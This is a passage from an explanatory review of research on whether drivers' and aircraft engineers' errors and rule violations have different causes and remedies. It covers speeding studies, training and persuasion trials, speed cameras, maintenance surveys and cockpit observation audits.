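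In a 1997 study by Dianne Parker, which Elliott and colleagues describe, researchers recorded the speeds of 726 drivers and later interviewed 318 of them at home. The theory explained between 56% and 63% of the variance in the speeding that these drivers reported, but only 10% to 11% of the variance in their recorded speeds.

Conner, Lawton and colleagues (2007), in *Application of the theory of planned behaviour*, found a similar drop. They added moral norms (whether the driver thinks speeding is wrong), anticipated regret and past behaviour to the theory. They then compared drivers' intentions with their speeds in a simulator and on the road, where cameras recorded them without their knowledge. Paris and Van den Broucke used satellite tracking to log the speeds of some of the civil servants in their study for three weeks.

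| Study | Variance explained in intention | Variance explained in recorded speed |
|---|---|---|
| Parker's 1997 study (318 drivers) | 47–56% | 10–11% |
| Conner and colleagues, on the road (303 drivers) | 76% | 17% |
| Conner and colleagues, simulator (83 drivers) | 82% | 35% |
| Paris and Van den Broucke, satellite tracking (up to 25 drivers analysed) | 36% | 9% (not significant) |

The tracking result is weak evidence against the theory because so few drivers had usable data. Intention and perceived control explained 33% of the variance in the number of speeding violations (as opposed to average speed), but with so few drivers, chance alone would produce a figure at least that high about one time in ten.

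Some of the drop may come from poor measurement of speed. A driver's speed at one spot depends on whether a lorry is in front of her, and Elliott and colleagues point out that such readings have limited reliability. They therefore had 74 people fill in a questionnaire and, a week later, drive a 5-kilometre simulated urban route. Age, sex and mileage explained 19% of the variance in how much of the route people spent speeding, and the theory added 24 percentage points. They reported a similar experiment with 150 participants in *Using the theory of planned behaviour to predict observed driving behaviour*, and intention was again the only part of the theory that predicted observed speeding. However, people in a simulator know that researchers are watching and may try to drive as they said they would.

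Somoray and colleagues give a higher figure, 36% to 48% of the variance in behaviour, but they combine observed behaviour with behaviour that drivers later reported. The 17% that Conner and colleagues found on real roads is probably a better guide to ordinary speeding. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4, compared with 0.24 between DBQ violations and recorded speed. Motives therefore do predict violations outside the questionnaire, though much less well than the headline figures suggest.

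Attitudes may also predict speeding because speeding shapes attitudes. Drivers who speed every day may come to approve of it, because people tend to adjust their attitudes to fit what they already do. Elliott and colleagues cite studies that followed attitudes and behaviour over time, which suggest that attitudes affect behaviour more than the reverse, but they accept that causality is difficult to establish.

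### Fear of punishment

In the theory of planned behaviour, a fine is just one of the outcomes that shape a driver's attitude. Deterrence theory gives punishment the main role and predicts that people will break a rule when they think they are unlikely to be caught or that the penalty will be mild.

In *What influences intentions to offend*, Love and Larue (2024) compared how well the two theories explain intentions to drink and drive. They found 19 suitable publications and pooled the results of 12. Attitudes, subjective norms and perceived control explained these intentions well. The perceived risk of punishment had no clear relationship with intention, though few of the studies had examined it. Having been punished personally made almost no difference, but experience of offending and of avoiding punishment predicted intentions well.

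These results resemble those from the North Sea oil platform, where supervision and punishment predicted much less of the workers' rule-breaking than other factors did. But they don't show that punishment fails to deter. The police are likely to catch the people who drink and drive most often. If a conviction reduced these people's drink-driving to the average level, a survey would find no difference between convicted and unconvicted drivers, even though the punishment had worked. Almost everyone in these surveys may also think that the police are unlikely to stop them, and a belief that hardly varies between people can't explain differences in their intentions. Researchers have better evidence that attitudes and norms cause violations than that fear of punishment prevents them, partly because they have studied fear of punishment less.

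### Skill, experience and age

Studies of the theory of planned behaviour mostly cover violations, so they do not establish that errors have different causes. Evidence on the causes of errors comes largely from tests of skill. In a typical hazard perception test, drivers watch film shot from behind the wheel and press a button as soon as they see a danger developing, such as a pedestrian about to step into the road.

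Hazard perception improves with experience. In *Developing a North American Static Hazard Perception Test*, Lyon, Borkenhagen and colleagues showed photographs of roads to novices with an average of ten weeks' experience and to young drivers with five years' experience. The novices reacted more slowly to the hazards and rated them as less hazardous. The lower ratings complicate the idea that errors and violations have separate causes, because a driver who underestimates a hazard may also be more willing to speed past it.

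The tests also predict errors that an observer can see. In *Predicting Older Adults' On-Road Driving Performance*, Ross, Scialfa and colleagues gave 57 healthy older people a hazard perception test and an on-road driving test. The hazard perception scores predicted hazardous errors on the road, a result that doesn't depend on drivers noticing or remembering their errors.

Ageing should increase errors, since it slows people's decisions and makes distractions harder to ignore. *Driving errors increase as you age*, an NNBW news report, describes a study of 266 healthy volunteers aged 70 to 88 in which the older participants made more errors, such as failing to check blind spots. But in *Age-related differences in driving behaviors among non-professional drivers in Egypt*, a survey of 1,764 drivers, those over 60 reported fewer violations, errors and lapses than middle-aged drivers, even after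 adjustment for sex, education, type of car and hours of driving. The older Egyptians may have driven more carefully to make up for slower reactions, or may have noticed and remembered fewer of their errors.

New drivers' DBQ error scores stay flat while their crash risk falls, and this is the result that fits the usual account least well. Their violation scores rise slightly over the same period, which de Winter and colleagues attribute to higher mileage and growing confidence. Hazard perception tests do show a difference between novices and experienced drivers, so the flat error scores are probably due to a problem with how drivers report their errors.

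But anyone who dismisses the errors scale here must also be cautious when its results support the theory. A noisy scale is more likely to hide a real difference between groups than to create a false one, so finding a difference on the errors scale deserves more weight than finding none.

### Sensation seeking and hazard perception

Sensation seeking (the appetite for new and intense experiences) and hazard perception are good candidates for factors that affect mainly violations or mainly errors. In the studies that de Winter and colleagues cite, sensation seeking correlated with violations on the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ) but not with errors, while hazard perception correlated much more strongly with errors (about 0.35) than with violations (about 0.10).

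Common method bias can't easily explain this pattern. A habit of ticking high numbers would raise the correlation between sensation seeking and both DBQ scores, so it would not produce 0.29 for violations and -0.07 for errors. Hazard perception is measured by a performance test, so its correlation with errors is not between two questionnaires. Chance is also unlikely to explain the sensation-seeking result. The group had only 101 members, but the gap of 0.36 between the two correlations is more than two and a half times the typical chance variation in a group of that size.

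But those 101 drivers had an average age of about 80, which makes them an odd group for studying thrill-seeking. *Personality and attitudes as predictors of risky driving among older drivers* (Lucidi, Mallia and colleagues, 2014) surveyed a larger group, 485 Italians with an average age of 68, and found that sensation seeking and hostility directly predicted both errors and lapses. All the measures came from one questionnaire, so the general factor in DBQ answers could be responsible. Still, studies have not consistently found sensation seeking to be unrelated to errors.

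Sensation seeking's link with violations is also less certain outside questionnaires. In Schwebel, Severson and colleagues' *Individual difference factors in risky driving*, sensation seeking was the best predictor of the violations that people reported, but no personality trait predicted risky driving in a virtual environment when the traits were analyzed together. The evidence for hazard perception is better than that for sensation seeking because hazard perception has predicted errors on real roads.

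### Two disorders as tests

Developmental coordination disorder, also known as dyspraxia, impairs the control of movement and often the judgement of distance, but does not affect intelligence. If errors depend on skill and violations depend on motives, drivers with the disorder should make more errors than other drivers but commit about as many violations.

Shipley, Esselaar and colleagues (2024), in *The self-reported driving and pedestrian behaviour of adults with developmental coordination disorder*, gave the DBQ to 46 drivers with the disorder and 58 without it. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average scores were:

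| | With the disorder | Without it | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.63 | Yes (p = 0.045) |
| Lapses | 2.87 | 1.89 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Ordinary violations | 1.76 | 1.93 | No (p = 0.161) |
| Aggressive violations | 1.84 | 1.92 | No (p = 0.514) |

The theory predicts this pattern, but the result for errors is fragile. A p-value of 0.045 means that if the groups were the same, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 22. With four scales to compare, the chance of at least one such fluke is nearly one in five. The difference in lapses is much too large to be a fluke. The study was also too small to rule out a modest difference in violations.

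Only nine of the 46 drivers with coordination disorder were men, compared with 26 of the other 58. Men report more violations, but going by the difference between men and women in Cohort II, this imbalance would shift the violations score by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Shipley and colleagues also did not check which drivers had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which often accompanies coordination disorder and could itself cause lapses.

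Drivers with ADHD showed a different pattern in *Driving behaviour in adults with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder* (Groom, van Loon and colleagues, 2015), which compared 22 drivers who had ADHD with 21 who did not. Those with ADHD reported more lapses and more violations. Their errors score was also higher (4.7 against 3.4), but not significantly. In a simulator they drove faster and spent more of the route over the speed limit, and their speeding was related to symptoms of hyperactivity and impulsiveness. If undiagnosed ADHD had caused the lapses among the drivers with coordination disorder, their violations should have been higher too, but they were not.

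People who know that they are clumsy might also be more ready to notice and admit their errors. Two findings make this less worrying. People with coordination disorder did not report more lapses than others on a similar questionnaire about walking near traffic. And in earlier simulator experiments, reviewed by Shipley and colleagues, drivers with the disorder took 50% longer to react to pedestrians in their path but tended to drive more slowly, so they had less skill without a greater taste for speed.

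One result from the walking questionnaire doesn't fit. People with the disorder said they were less likely to follow rules such as waiting for the green signal before crossing, although their pedestrian violation scores were no higher than other people's. Shipley and colleagues suggest that trouble judging traffic left these people in unsafe positions, and that they were not deliberately taking risks.

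The two disorders together are better evidence for partly separate causes than either is alone. Poor coordination seems to increase unintentional failures without increasing violations. ADHD seems to increase both violations and lapses, which fits Rowe and colleagues' suggestion that traits such as hyperactivity partly explain why errors and violations rise together in surveys.

### Norms and attitudes can predict errors too

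If attitudes and norms predicted errors as well as they predict violations, that would be evidence against the theory that the two have separate causes. *Understanding aberrant driving intentions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior* (El Hafidy, Rachad and Idri, 2024) reviewed 125 studies and sorted the behaviours into violations, decision errors, recognition errors and errors related to the driver's physical condition. Moral norms correlated with the intention to commit both violations and recognition errors. Descriptive norms, or beliefs about what other drivers do, correlated only with recognition errors.

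Nobody can plan to overlook a cyclist, so an intention to commit a recognition error makes no sense if taken literally. The studies must have asked about something drivers choose to do that makes them overlook things, such as using a phone at the wheel. Many people do this, so a driver's beliefs about what others do could well affect whether she does it too. In that case the norm influences her decision to pick up the phone, and she fails to see the cyclist because her attention is divided. Where the law bans phones at the wheel, picking one up is a violation that leads to an error, and El Hafidy and colleagues' result then depends partly on how they classified phone use.

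That explanation does not cover every case. Lucidi and colleagues found that older drivers with more positive attitudes to traffic safety scored lower on a combined measure of errors, lapses and violations. Common method bias could explain some of this association, but a driver who cares about safety may also leave more room, check her mirrors more often and stay off the road when she is tired. These habits would prevent errors without improving her eyesight or reactions.

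## Which remedies work on drivers' errors and violations

If drivers who care about safety make fewer errors, a campaign to change attitudes might reduce errors as well as violations. Surveys can't test this, because they measure drivers without changing them. Researchers have tested four broad remedies: skill training, persuasion, enforcement, and changes to car design and licensing rules. Many trials count crashes, which both errors and violations can cause, so a fall in crashes doesn't show which behaviour changed.

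### Hazard perception training

RAPT is an American computer program that teaches new drivers where to look for hidden dangers. Trainees see a series of photographs taken from the driver's seat and click where they would look if they were driving. In one series, a hedge hides part of a pedestrian crossing, and the correct place to click is the hedge. If a trainee misses the hazard twice, the program circles it in red and explains the danger.

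Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, recruited 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test at six California licensing offices. Each office gave everyone a training session of about 18 minutes one week and only a short test the next, so a driver's group depended on the week they passed. This is slightly weaker than randomisation, but the two groups were very similar in age, sex and neighbourhood.

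The trained drivers spotted an average of 2.0 of the nine hazards before training and 6.8 afterwards, although both tests used the same photographs. Over the next 12 months they averaged 0.082 crashes each, compared with 0.089 for the untrained drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trained men had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained men, while trained women had 10.7% more than untrained women. Only the result for men was statistically significant.

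The benefit for men may be due to chance. If the training affected both sexes equally, a difference this large would still occur about one time in 21. Men and women also improved equally on the hazard test, by 4.8 hazards each, so better hazard spotting should have protected both. Drivers with higher scores on the test did not have fewer crashes.

Thomas and colleagues also counted traffic violations and found that the training made no difference to the number. This fits the idea that skill training does not affect violations. In the areas where these drivers lived, convictions were more than four times as common as crashes, so a change in violations should have been easier to detect than a change in crashes. However, the driving records gave only a total, which would include offences committed by mistake.

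The best evidence that hazard training reduces errors comes from smaller studies that tracked drivers' eyes. In earlier tests of RAPT, which Thomas and colleagues summarise, trained novices looked at the critical part of a simulated scene 77% of the time, against 40% for untrained novices. On real roads the figures were 64% and 37%. These studies directly measured one kind of error, failing to look where a pedestrian might step out. According to NHTSA, the American federal road safety agency, a 2015 review of 19 training studies found that hazard perception improved in all of them, but none had measured crashes. NHTSA has since proposed another study of RAPT in two states, which would give the comparison group a placebo course and test everyone again after six months.

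### Courses for licensed drivers

Researchers have been testing courses for licensed drivers since at least the 1960s. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 24 randomised trials with more than 300,000 drivers, nearly all of them in the United States. In 20 of the trials, the drivers had bad records. Some received only a letter or a driving manual, while others attended several sessions with an instructor.

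Drivers who received some form of education were 4% less likely than the others to have a traffic offence recorded, and 2% less likely to crash. The true effect on crashes could plausibly range from a 4% reduction to a 1% increase. Ker and colleagues suspect that even the small fall in offences comes from flaws in the trials and from journals' preference for positive results. No type of education, whether a letter or an hour with an instructor, did substantially better than another.

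The theory predicts that if these courses mainly taught skill, they would reduce errors but not offences. The review doesn't test that prediction well, because the courses mixed skill with general advice, and a letter to someone with a bad record may also work as a warning. Ker and colleagues left out driving skill as an outcome because they could not be sure that more skilful drivers crash less. The drivers may therefore have made fewer errors without having noticeably fewer crashes.

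### Training that backfires

Some training seems to make drivers less safe. De Winter and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Katila and colleagues in which skid training improved people's handling of the car but also led to more speed violations. RoadSafe's *Where driver training and education can work* mentions evidence from Norway and Finland that skid training can lead young drivers to have more collisions, "presumably through over-confidence". That cause is only presumed, because a rise in collisions doesn't show what the drivers were thinking. They might have been no more confident in general but more willing to drive on icy days.

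The Dutch simulator study suggests how skill and speed may be linked. In some exercises the computer controlled the car's speed and the learners only had to stay in lane. Their errors fell along a simple curve:

errors per second = F₀ × tᵇ

Here t is the time spent practising, F₀ sets the starting level and b is a negative number that determines how fast people learn. Each doubling of practice time multiplies the error rate by 2ᵇ, which was about 0.72 for men and 0.75 for women, a reduction of roughly a quarter.

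In other exercises the learners chose their own pace. In one, they spent ten minutes repeatedly pulling away and stopping on an empty, straight road. As they practised, they got faster and committed more violations per minute. De Winter and colleagues found similar patterns in other self-paced exercises.

If practice reduces errors but increases violations, it supports separate remedies more strongly than if it leaves violations unchanged. But the violation in this exercise was moving the clutch too quickly, which is very different from speeding through a village. Faster learners also made more attempts per minute, so they may have committed more violations without being more likely to commit one on each attempt. The exercise also had no untrained group, so boredom could have made people hurry.

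Training can also backfire by getting people licensed sooner, even if it doesn't change how they drive. *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (2001) describes a trial in New Zealand in which young men who received driver education got their licences after 111 days, compared with 300 days for those who did not. For young women, the figures were 105 and 415 days. Even if the lessons had made them slightly better drivers, they were driving alone much earlier.

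### Persuasion

Persuasion is supposed to reduce violations by changing what people think of them. Box and Dorn (2023), in *A cluster randomised controlled trial (cRCT) evaluation of a pre-driver education intervention*, tested DriveFit, a course based on the theory of planned behaviour. Students aged 16 to 18 watched a 40-minute film styled as a talk show and then took part in a 45-minute online workshop. The film was meant to change particular beliefs, for example by explaining that hazards are easier to spot at the speed limit. In the workshop, students wrote "if-then" plans for situations that might tempt them to take risks.

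Box and Dorn analysed answers from 437 students at 22 schools and colleges in Devon, England. Students who had taken the course had safer attitudes to speeding and to using a phone at the wheel than those still waiting for it, both immediately afterwards and eight to ten weeks later. Their intentions about speeding also improved at first, but the improvement was no longer significant at the later survey. All the effects were small, partly because most students already gave safe answers before the course.

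Many of these students had not yet learned to drive, and the trial did not measure anyone's driving or errors. Intentions only weakly predict recorded speed, so a small improvement in intentions probably means an even smaller reduction in speeding.

Persuasion can also backfire, especially when it relies on fear. Box and Dorn describe an experiment in which people who watched a film about road trauma then drove faster than people who watched a neutral film. In another, young drivers who saw a frightening film in virtual reality reported more risky driving afterwards, while those who saw a film modelling safe driving reported less. Box and Dorn suggest that frightening messages make some people defensive, particularly young men.

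The most impressive figure they cite comes from an Australian programme that barely mentioned driving. It taught teenagers to reflect on their own strengths and weaknesses, cope with risky situations and look out for their friends. The young drivers who took part had a 44% lower relative risk of crashing. That is far better than the results of the driving courses, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Even a replicated result would not show that the programme reduced violations, since teenagers who look out for one another might also be more attentive drivers.

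### Enforcement

The evidence for speed cameras is stronger than for training or persuasion. *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (2010), another Cochrane review, covers 35 studies. Compared with roads without cameras, the share of vehicles breaking the limit fell by 14% to 65%, and average speeds fell by 1% to 15%. Near the cameras, crashes of all kinds fell by 8% to 49%, and fatal and serious crashes by 11% to 44%.

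Every study that measured speeds or crashes reported a reduction, but many had weak methods, and the studies differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. Authorities often put cameras where there have been a lot of crashes recently. If some of those crashes were due to chance, the number would probably have fallen without a camera. That could exaggerate the cameras' effect on crashes, but it is less likely to explain the fall in speeding.

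These results suggest that a remedy can work even when it predicts behaviour poorly. Supervision and punishment explained little of the rule-breaking on the North Sea platform, and the perceived risk of punishment had no clear link with intentions to drink and drive. Yet speed cameras, which work by detection and punishment, seem to reduce speeding substantially. A camera can change what every passing driver expects, even if almost all of them previously expected to get away with speeding.

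Speed cameras may reduce errors as well as violations. A large yellow camera box by the road, or a sign warning of one, also alerts drivers who have missed the speed limit or drifted over it without noticing. Researchers who count speeding cars can't distinguish these drivers from those who slow down to avoid a fine.

Insurers and researchers have also tried monitoring individual drivers. In Driver2020, a British trial for which 28,521 learners and new drivers aged 17 to 24 registered, one group was offered an app that scored their driving and rewarded good scores with treats such as coffee vouchers. *Driver2020* (Helman and Weekley, 2024) reports that the app did not reduce collisions and that only 16% of those offered it ever used it. Those who used it described their own driving as more careless and risky than the comparison group described theirs. The app may have made them worse drivers,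 or its feedback may have reminded them of faults that other drivers forget. However, SIRA's *NSW Young Drivers Telematics Trial*, which analysed 1.8 million kilometres of recorded driving in Australia, concluded that monitoring improved young drivers' behaviour overall.

### Design

Intelligent speed assistance identifies the local speed limit from road signs or a digital map, then warns the driver or holds the car's speed down. A version that the driver can't override prevents both deliberate and accidental speeding, but one that only warns is mainly a remedy for errors, because a driver who means to speed can ignore it. How much speeding is prevented by a system that drivers can override depends on which drivers override it and how often, which only trials on real roads can establish.

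Licensing rules can also reduce both errors and violations. Under graduated licensing, new drivers must spend a minimum period learning, and then for some months may not drive at night or carry passengers their own age without supervision. Helman and Weekley say that these systems have reduced risk in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, while education and training have been less successful. A 17-year-old driving three friends at midnight may be more likely to miss a hazard and more tempted to show off. If he obeys the restrictions, he doesn't make the trip, which prevents both the error and the violation.

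Ker and colleagues call this a systems approach, which came from industrial safety. It assumes that people will keep making errors at a fairly predictable rate, and puts the main responsibility on those who build and run the roads. A designer who takes this approach may not need to know whether a driver's unsafe act was deliberate, which makes the distinction between errors and violations less useful for choosing a remedy than its advocates suggest.

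### The missing crossed test

The claim about remedies requires a crossed test, which tries both kinds of remedy on both kinds of behaviour. Among these studies, the learner-driver part of *Driver2020* (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It randomly assigned learners to online hazard perception training, an education course, a logbook app that encouraged more practice, or no intervention. The education course, a day in a classroom that later moved online because of the pandemic, covered knowledge, skills and self-monitoring. For a year after passing the driving test, participants in every group reported their collisions, near misses, unsafe events and speeding.

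None of the groups had fewer collisions than the comparison group, but few people had taken up what they were offered. Only 11% of those offered the hazard training completed any of its three modules, and 5% of those offered the education course took any of it. The share was higher among people who answered all the surveys, probably around 30% for the hazard training. Even if the training had halved collisions among those who took it, the total for their group would have fallen by only about 15%, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

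Weekley and colleagues therefore also compared the people who had taken part in each course with similar people from the comparison group. The table gives the averages for the first three months after the driving test. Speeding is scored from 0 (never) to 100 (all the time). Lower scores are better on every measure.

| | Near misses per 1,000 miles | Unsafe events score | Speeding score |
|---|---|---|---|
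| Hazard training | 0.9 | 9.1 | 11.4 |
| Its comparison group | 1.1 | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| Education course | 1.3 | 9.7 | 15.8 |
| Its comparison group | 1.2 | 9.7 | 14.7 |

If the theory were right, the hazard training should have reduced near misses and the education course should have reduced speeding. The only difference in the table that Weekley and colleagues treat as statistically significant is that people who took the hazard training reported less speeding. They cite earlier research in which drivers with better hazard perception chose lower speeds in dangerous situations. A driver who has learned to imagine a child behind a parked van may no longer want to drive past it at 40, in which case skill training would reduce violations as well as errors.

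That result is weak evidence against the theory. The difference had disappeared by months 7 to 12, when the scores were 17.7 and 17.4. It was not significant among people who had completed at least two modules, who should have benefited most, although that group was smaller. With so many comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance. The analysis is also limited to people who chose to take a course, so randomisation gives it much less protection against bias.

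The trial is no better evidence for the theory. Near misses are a loose measure of errors, because violations such as tailgating also cause them. The education course did not rely on persuasion alone, and drivers who took it did not differ significantly from the others in their attitudes to speed enforcement. If the course didn't change attitudes, the trial can't show whether changing them would reduce speeding.

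The case for separate remedies on the road therefore rests mostly on studies that measured either errors or violations, but not both. The eye-tracking experiments, which didn't measure speeding, show that hazard training makes novices look in the right places. The camera studies show that cameras reduce speeding, but not whether they change how often drivers fail to look. Comparing the two sets of results can't settle the question, because the drivers, roads and measures were all different. The RAPT trial did test one remedy on both crashes and violations, and its result for violations is some evidence that skill training doesn't affect them. There is much less evidence that persuasion and enforcement don't affect errors, and cameras may even prevent some, because a driver who slows down for one has more time to notice a cyclist.

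Researchers could properly test whether errors and violations need different remedies by assigning new drivers at random to hazard training, a campaign against speeding, both or neither. Existing in-car instruments could record where the drivers look and how fast they go. If either remedy improved both looking and speed, the case for choosing a remedy by the type of behaviour would be much weaker.

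## Evidence from airline cockpits and aircraft maintenance

Aircraft engineers and pilots work to written procedures, so departures from the rules are easier to identify in aviation than on the road. Their employers set their deadlines, supply their tools and write many of their rules. Studies of aviation can therefore test whether violations depend on working conditions as well as on what people think and want.

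### Errors and shortcuts in the hangar

In *Associations between errors and contributing factors in aircraft maintenance*, Hobbs and Williamson (2003) analysed 619 safety occurrences reported through a questionnaire. The actions of maintenance staff played a part in 96% of them. Memory lapses were associated with fatigue, and rule violations with time pressure. This roughly fits the theory that errors and violations have different causes, since tiredness weakens memory and attention, while a deadline gives an engineer a reason to skip a step.

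A report from Australia's transport accident investigator, ATSB (2001), gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same survey, though it counts 610 occurrences. The investigators sent questionnaires to about 4,600 licensed engineers, and 1,359 replied. Analysts classified 18% of the unsafe acts that the engineers described as memory lapses and 16% as "procedure shortcuts", ATSB's name for violations. They also judged which factors, such as fatigue or poor training, had contributed to each occurrence.

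To find out whether a type of act goes with a factor, researchers compare how often the two appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

expected count = (occurrences with the factor × occurrences with the act) / all occurrences

Fatigue contributed to 74 of the occurrences, or about 12%. If fatigue were unrelated to memory lapses, about 18% of those 74, or 13, should have involved one. ATSB says the share was almost twice as high, which implies about 25. The difference of 12 is more than three times the typical random variation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

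A method called correspondence analysis makes this comparison for every pair of acts and factors and draws the results as a map. Acts appear close to the factors that accompany them more often than expected. ATSB reads its map as follows:

| Unsafe act | Factors closest to it |
|---|---|
| Memory lapse | Time pressure and, less closely, fatigue |
| Slip | Equipment problems and fatigue |
| Mistake in an unfamiliar situation | Poor training |
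| Mistake in a familiar situation, such as an unchecked assumption | Poor procedures, poor coordination and earlier errors |
| Procedure shortcut | Time pressure and, less closely, equipment problems |

Time pressure is the factor most closely associated with both memory lapses and shortcuts, so Hobbs and Williamson are right to link it to violations but leave out its link to lapses. The ATSB expects that reducing time pressure would cut both.

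Fatigue is more likely to affect errors but not violations, since it appears on the map near lapses and slips but not near shortcuts. Hobbs adds that sleepiness seems to cause failures to carry out an intention more than failures of thinking, and that engineers' memory lapses peak at around 3 to 4 a.m. However, one engineer told the ATSB that the early hours also bring "a temptation to take shortcuts". The link between training and mistakes in unfamiliar situations supports HSE's advice that training remedies mistakes rather than slips.

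### What the engineers' reports leave out

The engineers described only work that had gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. Time pressure contributed to 23.5% of the occurrences, but nobody recorded how often it was present when the work went well. The survey data can therefore be used to compare one kind of unsafe act with another, but not to estimate how much a tight deadline raises the risk of either.

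The analysts' list of factors also had no category for an engineer's attitudes. The nearest was "procedures", which covered both badly written instructions and deviations that managers or staff routinely accepted. So the survey could not have found that attitudes cause shortcuts, even if they do.

Just under half of the occurrences had happened more than a year earlier, and the engineers chose which ones to report. ATSB accepts that they may not have known all the circumstances, or may have fitted their accounts to their own theories about why errors happen. Someone who skipped a step may also find it easier to blame the deadline than to admit that the step seemed pointless. Errors that nobody noticed are missing from the reports.

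In the same survey, 63% of engineers said that in the past year they had corrected a colleague's error without documenting it, to protect that person from blame.

### How common violations are

In a European study that Hobbs cites, 34% of aircraft engineers acknowledged breaking the formal procedure on their most recent task. Their most common explanations were that there was a quicker or easier way, or that the procedure was unclear. In an Australian survey, over 30% of respondents had signed off a task before it was finished, and over 90% had done a task without the correct tools or equipment.

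These explanations are plausible. Hobbs describes an American survey in which only 18% of maintenance technicians agreed that the manual gave the easiest way to do a procedure, and only 13% thought its writer understood how they did maintenance. In another survey, about half of airline maintenance staff had used a "black book", a personal notebook of unofficial technical data, in the previous six months.

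Nine out of ten engineers have worked without the right tools, so a few careless individuals can't explain the practice. Managers often tolerate such shortcuts because they help get aircraft out on time. One engineer told the ATSB that "Management tell us to follow the procedures to the letter", but then tell engineers to use common sense and not be obstructive.

Hobbs and Williamson (2002), in *Unsafe acts and unsafe outcomes in aircraft maintenance*, set out to test whether the DBQ's distinction between violations, skill-based errors and mistakes applied to aircraft maintenance. Their work that year linked routine violations with incidents that affected the safety of the aircraft, and skill-based errors with injuries to workers, according to *Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance*, a review by Key, Schroeder and colleagues (2022) for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).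 If errors and violations lead to different kinds of harm, a company that counts only injuries could miss much of the harm from violations.

### Stress, norms and safety climate

The Australian psychologist Gerard Fogarty and his colleagues surveyed military maintenance engineers to find out how working conditions lead to errors. Much of their research concerns safety climate, which is how workers perceive their organisation's policies, procedures and rewards relating to safety.

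Fogarty (2004), in *The Role of Organizational and Individual Variables in Aircraft Maintenance Performance*, surveyed 240 engineers at the Australian Army's two main helicopter repair bases. Stress had the highest correlation with self-reported errors (r = 0.48), followed by poor psychological health (r = 0.31). Engineers who thought their training was good reported slightly fewer errors (r = -0.19). Errors correlated even more weakly with the unit's focus on safety (r = -0.12).

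Fogarty then built a path model, a set of equations in which some variables affect others directly and some act through a variable in between. Each arrow in the model has a coefficient, usually between -1 and 1, and the size of an indirect effect is the product of the coefficients along the route. A better safety climate went with less strain, a combination of stress and poor psychological health (-0.67), and more strain went with more errors (0.78). The indirect effect of climate on errors by this route is therefore:

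-0.67 × 0.78 = -0.52

The model fit the data without a direct path from climate to errors. Fogarty concludes that a bad climate puts pressure on people, and that errors begin when they succumb to that pressure.

The individual coefficients should be interpreted cautiously, because they can depend heavily on what else is in the model. For example, the model also has a positive arrow from morale to errors (0.28), which taken literally means that happier engineers make more errors. Fogarty explains that this happens because morale and strain are correlated, and that the sign reverses when he removes the arrow from strain.

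Later research also examined violations. Fogarty and Worth's *Modelling Errors and Violations in High-Risk Industries* summarises three studies. The last asked 307 engineers from the Australian army, navy and air force about their violations and their willingness to commit them. Safety climate affected violations directly but errors only indirectly, and engineers who committed more violations also made more errors. Fogarty and Worth conclude that errors and violations have different origins. In a related study, *A test of direct and indirect pathways linking safety climate, psychological health*, violations and psychological health together predicted 58% of the variance in errors.

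*Safety climate and the theory of planned behaviour* (2003) used the theory of planned behaviour, which researchers had already used to explain speeding, to study violations by 308 aircraft maintenance workers. It measured the workers' attitudes to violations, their intentions, group norms, workplace pressures and their views of management's attitude to safety. Group norms and management's attitudes predicted violations both directly and through other variables. The study recommends adding management's attitudes to the theory, which makes sense for employees. Its sample is so close in size to Fogarty and Worth's that the two may be largely the same people, so the two studies should not count as independent confirmation.

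In these models, strain predicted errors, norms and management's attitudes predicted violations, and safety climate predicted both. This supports the view that errors and violations have partly separate causes, but less firmly than Fogarty and Worth suggest. The planned behaviour study did not measure errors, so it can't show that norms don't affect them. Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on which intervening variables the researchers measured. If they had measured staff shortages or missing tools, for instance, they might have found that climate affected violations through these, making that effect indirect as well.

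All these measures come from the engineers' own answers, so common method bias is a risk. Fogarty checked for it by measuring how positive or negative people generally felt. These feelings explained only 6% of the variance in errors, compared with 45% for the whole model. But the final errors scale had three items, such as "I make errors in my job from time to time", and a modest reliability of 0.60. The surveys also took place at a single point in time, so the link between stress and errors could arise partly because making errors is stressful.

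Among Fogarty's 240 engineers, fatigue had almost no correlation with errors (-0.05), which is hard to reconcile with Hobbs and Williamson's results. An earlier study of 106 army engineers had found a correlation of 0.25. The fatigue scale measured things like overall sleep quality, while ATSB's analysts looked for tiredness at the time of the incident. Someone who usually sleeps well can still be tired at four in the morning and forget an oil cap, so the incident reports are probably better evidence of the effects of fatigue.

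Fogarty and Worth also found that engineers committed violations whether or not they were willing to. In focus groups, engineers said that shortages and work pressure often forced them to depart from procedures, and that they relied on their skill to keep the work safe. Unlike a driver on a quiet road, who can usually obey the speed limit if he wants to, an engineer without the right tool must break the procedure or delay the aircraft. A campaign to change engineers' attitudes won't fix that shortage.

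### Observing crews on normal flights

Researchers know more about what pilots do because they have watched pilots at work. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat on a scheduled flight and records what goes wrong and how the crew deals with it. The method began in 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots were using their teamwork training on ordinary flights.

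Pilots might behave unusually well if they thought the observer could get them into trouble. Klinect, Murray and colleagues, in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, describe how the programme tries to prevent this. Any crew can refuse an observer, who then takes another flight. Observers don't record names, dates or flight numbers. The company that runs most of the audits requires the airline and its pilots' association to sign an agreement that nobody will use the data to discipline pilots. By 2003, after more than 2,200 flights, the company knew of no pilot who had been disciplined for something an observer saw.

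Most observers are ordinary pilots from the same airline, and their training takes about five days. After the observations, a panel from the airline checks every recorded error against the written procedures. For example, the panel would remove an error if the pilot had missed a call that no procedure required.

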